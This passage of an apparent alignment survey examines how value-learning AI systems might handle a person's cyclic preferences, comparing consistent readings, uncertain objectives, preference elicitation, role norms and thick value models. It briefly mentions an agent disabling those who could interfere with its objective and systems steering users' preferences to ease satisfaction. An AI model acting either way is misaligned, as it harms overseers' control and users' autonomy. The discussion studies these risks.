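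It is also unclear how an agent should learn the rules. Thomason points out that a case that goes against a default rule may be evidence that the rule is wrong, or may just be an exception. He doubts that anyone has a good account of how to tell the difference. The agents described above avoid this question because they never delete a rule, but add rules and priorities whenever the judge objects.

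Priorities can be inconsistent too. Suppose the funder has a rule in favour of each grant and ranks the rules by her majority preferences, with A's above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's. Horty's definition excludes such a ranking, because priorities must be transitive and no rule can have priority over itself. If we allowed it, each rule would have a stronger rule against it, so none would bind and she would have no obligation to fund anything. She would do better with no priorities, since under the cautious reading she would then be obliged to fund one of the grants.

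A learning agent could end up in this position if its judges disagreed. Suppose one judge objects when the agent fails to attempt a rescue, and another objects when it pushes someone off the bridge to reach the person in the water. The agent will then give each rule priority over the other. The next time the rules conflict, neither will bind, and the agent will be free to continue its delivery. Further corrections won't help, because the agent never removes a priority. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work, but it is likely to be common, since even individual annotators often contradict themselves.

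An order of priority also can't show how much more important one reason is than another. If saving a life has priority over keeping a promise, it has priority over keeping a hundred promises, because Horty's definition compares rules one at a time. The weaker reasons never combine to outweigh the stronger one, although people often think they should. A small chance of saving a life would also take priority over keeping a promise whose breach was certain to do serious harm, unless someone added a rule for such cases. In Horty's more flexible version, reasons can themselves support priorities, so the order can change with the circumstances. This helps with exceptions but still doesn't measure importance.

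Numerical weights would solve this problem, but the funder would again have the difficulty of finding the right ones. She may know that saving a life matters more than keeping a promise without knowing how many broken promises one life is worth. An order of priority lets her act on what she does know, but it helps less when many small considerations oppose a large one.

Treating convictions as default rules can also change what they mean. If Ravi took "all taxes are illegitimate" as a default with an exception for income tax, his judgments would no longer conflict, but he would have given up the claim that *all* taxes are illegitimate. The change is small for someone who always expected exceptions, as most people do with promises, but much larger for someone who believes all five of Arrhenius's conditions, because she believes each holds without exception.

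## What should a system that learns human values do with lasting inconsistency?

Suppose the funder asks an AI system to manage her giving. She has discounted the influences she rejects, such as flattery and attractive brochures, and has thought hard about what remains. She still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The system cannot act on all three preferences, and nothing it has learned about her shows which one to ignore.

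Researchers have proposed several ways to proceed. The system could keep more than one consistent interpretation of the person's preferences and act only where they agree. It could ask her again, allowing for the possibility that her answer will create a preference rather than report one. Or it could stop trying to match her preferences and follow standards that suit its job.

### Acting where consistent readings agree

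Dropping any one of the funder's preferences leaves a consistent ranking, so the system has three readings of what she wants. This table shows which grant ranks higher in each pair under each reading.

| Preference dropped | Ranking | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| A over B | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| B over C | C, A, B | A | C | C |

The three readings split two to one on every pair, so a majority vote among them would bring back the cycle. If she thinks a fourth grant, D, is worse than each of the other three, all three readings put D last, and the system can reject it without deciding which of her preferences to give up. If most of the proposals she receives are like D, the system can do much of its work this way.

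The result depends on which readings the system includes. One reading that fits any behaviour is that the funder wants the opposite of what she does. If the system included it, the readings would no longer agree about D. Someone therefore has to exclude such readings, using normative assumptions that can't be inferred from her behaviour.

Requiring agreement can also favour whatever happens by default. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, discuss a rule from Carroll and colleagues for people whose preferences change, which selects plans that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might have. They expect it would often select doing nothing. Suppose the funder's money goes to A unless the system intervenes. Moving it to C would be better under two readings but not under the one that ranks A first, so the money stays with A. If the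 default were B or C, the money would stay there instead.

### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

Eckersley argues for building uncertainty into a system's objectives. Philosophers have not agreed on which condition to give up in response to the impossibility theorems, so he thinks deploying a high-stakes system that simply gives one up would be irresponsible. His first alternative is a partial order, which can rank two outcomes, treat them as equal or leave the comparison open. He points out that when a person can't say which option is better, current systems assume either that she doesn't know or that the options are about equally good, but she may be torn between aims she cannot trade off.

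He proves that leaving one comparison open is never enough to break a cycle. Suppose the system keeps A over B and B over C, and leaves open only the comparison between A and C. The two preferences it kept imply that A is better than C, so that comparison isn't really open. The system has to leave at least two comparisons open. It could keep A over B, the funder's strongest preference, and leave C unranked against both. It then would not fund B when A is available. Acting only on agreement is more cautious, because it keeps none of the three preferences, but it avoids having to choose which one to keep.

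In Eckersley's second alternative, the system assigns a probability to each claim that one outcome is better than another. Every consistent ranking of the three grants goes against at least one of the funder's preferences. The probabilities the system assigns to each preference being wrong must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 1/3 or more. Giving the three readings equal weight achieves this minimum. For a cycle of *n* judgments, the minimum is 1/*n*. The system can't use the funder's choice rates as its probabilities, because no fixed mixture of consistent rankings produces those rates.

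Probabilities allow more decision rules than a partial order does. The system could take the option most likely to be best if it leads the next one by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. Or it could choose at random among the options that are likely enough to be best. With equal weights, A, B and C each have a 1/3 chance of being best, so the system would either ask the funder or choose at random, depending on the rule. Eckersley defends random choice on the grounds that it does not systematically favour some objectives over others. This is a real advantage over hundreds of decisions, but a small one for a single grant.

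He also suggests that uncertain objectives are safer. An agent that is certain which outcome is best may have reason to disable anyone who could interfere. He conjectures, but has not proved, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would disable only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

### Rival hypotheses and moral uncertainty

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is correct. Eckersley's probabilities make sense if there is a correct ranking of outcomes that we don't know and perhaps could never know. There may be no correct choice among the three readings of the funder, even though they look like rival hypotheses.

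If she thinks there is a right way to weigh cost against trust and that she hasn't found it yet, a probability of 1/3 expresses a degree of belief. Evidence, such as a study of how often trusted directors deliver what they promise, could change that probability, and it might be worth delaying a grant to get it. But if she holds all three preferences firmly and has no further view about which should give way, there may be no fact about which reading is hers. In that case, studying her for longer would not help, and the equal weights would only reflect the system's decision to treat her convictions alike.

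Moral uncertainty also requires considering more possibilities. Three of the six possible rankings of the grants, such as A, C, B, go against two of the funder's preferences. Someone who is uncertain which grant is really best should give these rankings some probability, because the funder could be wrong about both preferences. But they are poor interpretations of what she wants, since she could become consistent by giving up only one preference.

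Agreement among the readings is also only weak evidence that D is a bad grant. The funder's judgments commit her to rejecting D under all three readings, but all three are based on her judgments, and she may have misjudged D.

Even so, there are good reasons not to reduce the readings to one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that treats an open question as settled may steer people towards, for example, a particular career before they have formed a preference. They also think a system may need to keep several defensible sets of conclusions when a person's normative premises conflict and none clearly defeats the others.

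### Letting the answer form the preference

The system could ask the funder, but her answer may not reflect a preference she already had. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often construct preferences as they express them. What people say they prefer depends on whether they have to choose between the options, rate them or price them. Choosing can also change what people prefer. They tend to think better of an option once they have picked it and worse of the one they turned down, especially if they had no strong preference to begin with. The funder's preference for C over A is her weakest, so if the system makes her choose between them again, she may come to prefer whichever she picks.

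This could be a good outcome. If she has never decided how to weigh cost against trust, she would give the system something it could not have inferred from her past choices by deciding during an interview. The resulting ranking would also have a better claim to guide action than one produced by a rule for dropping preferences, because she would have made the decision herself.

But the system influences her answer. Suppose it begins with the cost per life saved, and she settles on A. If it had begun with a profile of C's director, she might have settled on C and been just as happy with her choice a month later. Her later satisfaction therefore can't show which way of asking was better. A system trained to maximise her satisfaction would also have an incentive to steer her towards whichever preference is easiest to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which recommender systems made people's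 consumption more alike over time without improving their overall satisfaction.

Kanwal and Tran respond by treating a person's preferences as one of the things that a system affects. In their model, the world, the person's preferences and her beliefs all change at each step, depending on what the system does and how it presents the options. The system tries to improve her well-being under five constraints:

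- Inner coherence: It should not cause too much conflict between different layers of preference, which range from momentary wants to lasting values.
- Reflective endorsement: When she looks back at the end of the period, she should not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- Bounded influence: Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
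- Epistemic integrity: The system should not make the factual errors behind her preferences worse.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: The less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Bounded influence addresses steering most directly, but it is hard to choose a baseline for someone whose preference forms during the interview. Without an interview, the funder would keep her cycle, so if that is the baseline, any interview that resolves the cycle moves her away from it. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor. A human adviser could similarly be the baseline for the funder's system, but advisers influence people too.

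The other constraints don't solve this problem. The system has influenced the person who looks back and approves. Inner coherence compares different layers of preference, so it could miss a conflict between two values in the same layer, such as cost and trust. Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch, and leave the choice of baseline and the size of the limits to later work.

Another safeguard would be to remove the system's incentive to steer the funder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, building on a proposal by Thornley, describe a system that has complete preferences about how well it performs a given task, but no preference between one task and another. Such a system would try to carry out the funder's decision well whether she chose A or C, but would have no preference about which she chose. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build this at scale. The system would also still have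 to present the grants in some order, which could influence her.

### Standards for a social role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a system with a broad job should follow standards suited to its social role instead of trying to match people's preferences. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should do what a good assistant would do. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that these preferences can be incomplete, change over time and conflict across contexts, so it is unclear which ones a system should match. A single reward function may still be good enough for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to weigh their aims against each other.

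On their account, a good assistant recognises that some choices are hard. It helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better, and it remains neutral about the result. The funder's assistant could tell her that her preferences form a cycle, explain how the grants differ in cost and trust, and leave the decision to her. It wouldn't need a ranking of the grants to do this well.

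Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already works partly in this way, because annotators usually judge whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, not whether it suits their own preferences. However, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the same annotator's judgments of harm can conflict. Replacing preferences with standards therefore doesn't guarantee consistent training data.

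Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards. They expect people to agree on norms and principles more easily than on a ranking of all outcomes. If people haven't agreed, the system could follow the norms they would have agreed to if they had negotiated. Each person could also use a system that follows her own goals, if it has little effect on others. For systems that could do serious harm to others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

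But negotiated norms can conflict too. Suppose donors and charities agree that a giving assistant must follow the donor's wishes and honour her promises to charities. If the funder promised this year's grant to C and now wants to fund A, the assistant cannot do both. Treating the norms as default rules would stop the conflict from justifying absurd conclusions, but someone would still have to decide which norm has priority. If the negotiation is hypothetical, the system must also work out what the funder would have agreed to. That depends on which terms she would prefer, and those preferences could form a cycle too.

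This objection limits the proposal but does not defeat it. A short list of norms for one kind of system is much easier to check for conflicts than a person's preferences about everything, and the people who negotiated the list can amend it. They are unlikely to foresee every conflict, so they also need to agree on what the system should do when one arises.

### Thick models of value

Conflicts may be easier to resolve if the system knows why people hold their values. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise two common ways of representing values. A preference ranking records what someone prefers but not why. Written principles such as "be helpful" don't specify how they relate to each other, so adding "but be safe" can create conflicts that nobody predicted.

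Reliance on preferences seems to be common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. The sample came from work that cites four influential papers, mostly on training with human feedback, so it may overstate how common this is in the field.

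Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and represent how values relate to people's reasons and to each other. One such model counts a criterion as a value only if people use it to make choices and it is not merely a means to something else. Their most relevant suggestion for the funder is to look for a third value that explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, honesty and tact can conflict, but respect for the listener may explain when each matters more.

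The funder might similarly realise that she cares about cost and trust because she wants to use her money responsibly. Trust in the directors would then matter most when nobody can check a charity's results. If independent auditors check all three charities, she should go by cost, which gives the ranking A, B, C. Dropping her weakest preference gives the same ranking, but her wish to use her money responsibly also gives her a reason to stop preferring C to A.

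She may find no such value, or more than one. If she also values trust out of loyalty to the directors, an audit won't make trust matter less to her. If someone believes every condition in one of Arrhenius's impossibility theorems, no third value could preserve them all, because no ordering satisfies them together. A third value could at most give that person a reason to reject one of the conditions.

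Edelman and colleagues describe a working example, Moral Graph Elicitation, by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about what they would attend to in a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people at first wanted the chatbot to cite the Bible against abortion, but later focused on whether the girl could consult trusted mentors. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by following one value rather than another in that situation. An algorithm uses these judgments to identify the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

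This is good evidence that people can accept the procedure, but it doesn't show that the resulting values are free of conflict. Judgments about which of two values is wiser are pairwise comparisons, so they can form a cycle too. The interviewer may also influence what people say they value. Edelman and colleagues say that how to distinguish moral help from subtle manipulation is an open question, and they describe thick models in general as "still mostly theoretical".

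### When the system must act at once

Suppose the funder can't be reached, and her money will be wasted if the system doesn't make a grant by midnight. She considers wasting it worse than funding any of the three grants. The table compares what each approach could do.

| Approach | What it needs | What it does at midnight | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among readings | A list of acceptable readings | Rules out wasting the money, then draws lots among A, B and C | The choice of readings or of the default settles the matter |
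| Forming a preference by asking | The funder's time and a limit on influence | Makes the grant that leaves her the most options | The system shapes the preference it is meant to learn |
| Norms for a role | Standards agreed in advance | Follows the rule for such cases, if there is one | The norms conflict in a case that nobody foresaw |
| Thick models of value | Knowledge of her reasons | Applies a third value, if she has already accepted one | There is no such value, or more than one |

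Keeping her options open helps the system choose only if some grants are easier to reverse than others. If A accepts quarterly instalments and the others require the full sum at once, the system could pay A's first instalment and let her decide about the rest later. This would be a sensible way to gain time, though it wouldn't show which charity is better.

The system could also combine these approaches. It could rule out wasting the money, since the readings agree on that, then choose a reversible grant if there is one, and otherwise follow a rule that the funder accepted for such cases. The rule might be to keep any promise she has made or, if there is none, to draw lots. This rule would not fit or explain her choices among A, B and C, but the system could justify following it because she authorised it.

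That authority has limits, because her acceptance of the rule is a judgment that could conflict with her other judgments. If she agreed to draw lots and the system draws B, she will still prefer A. The system should therefore tell her how it chose. It should not count the grant as evidence of what she prefers, because it would then be learning her values from its own decisions.
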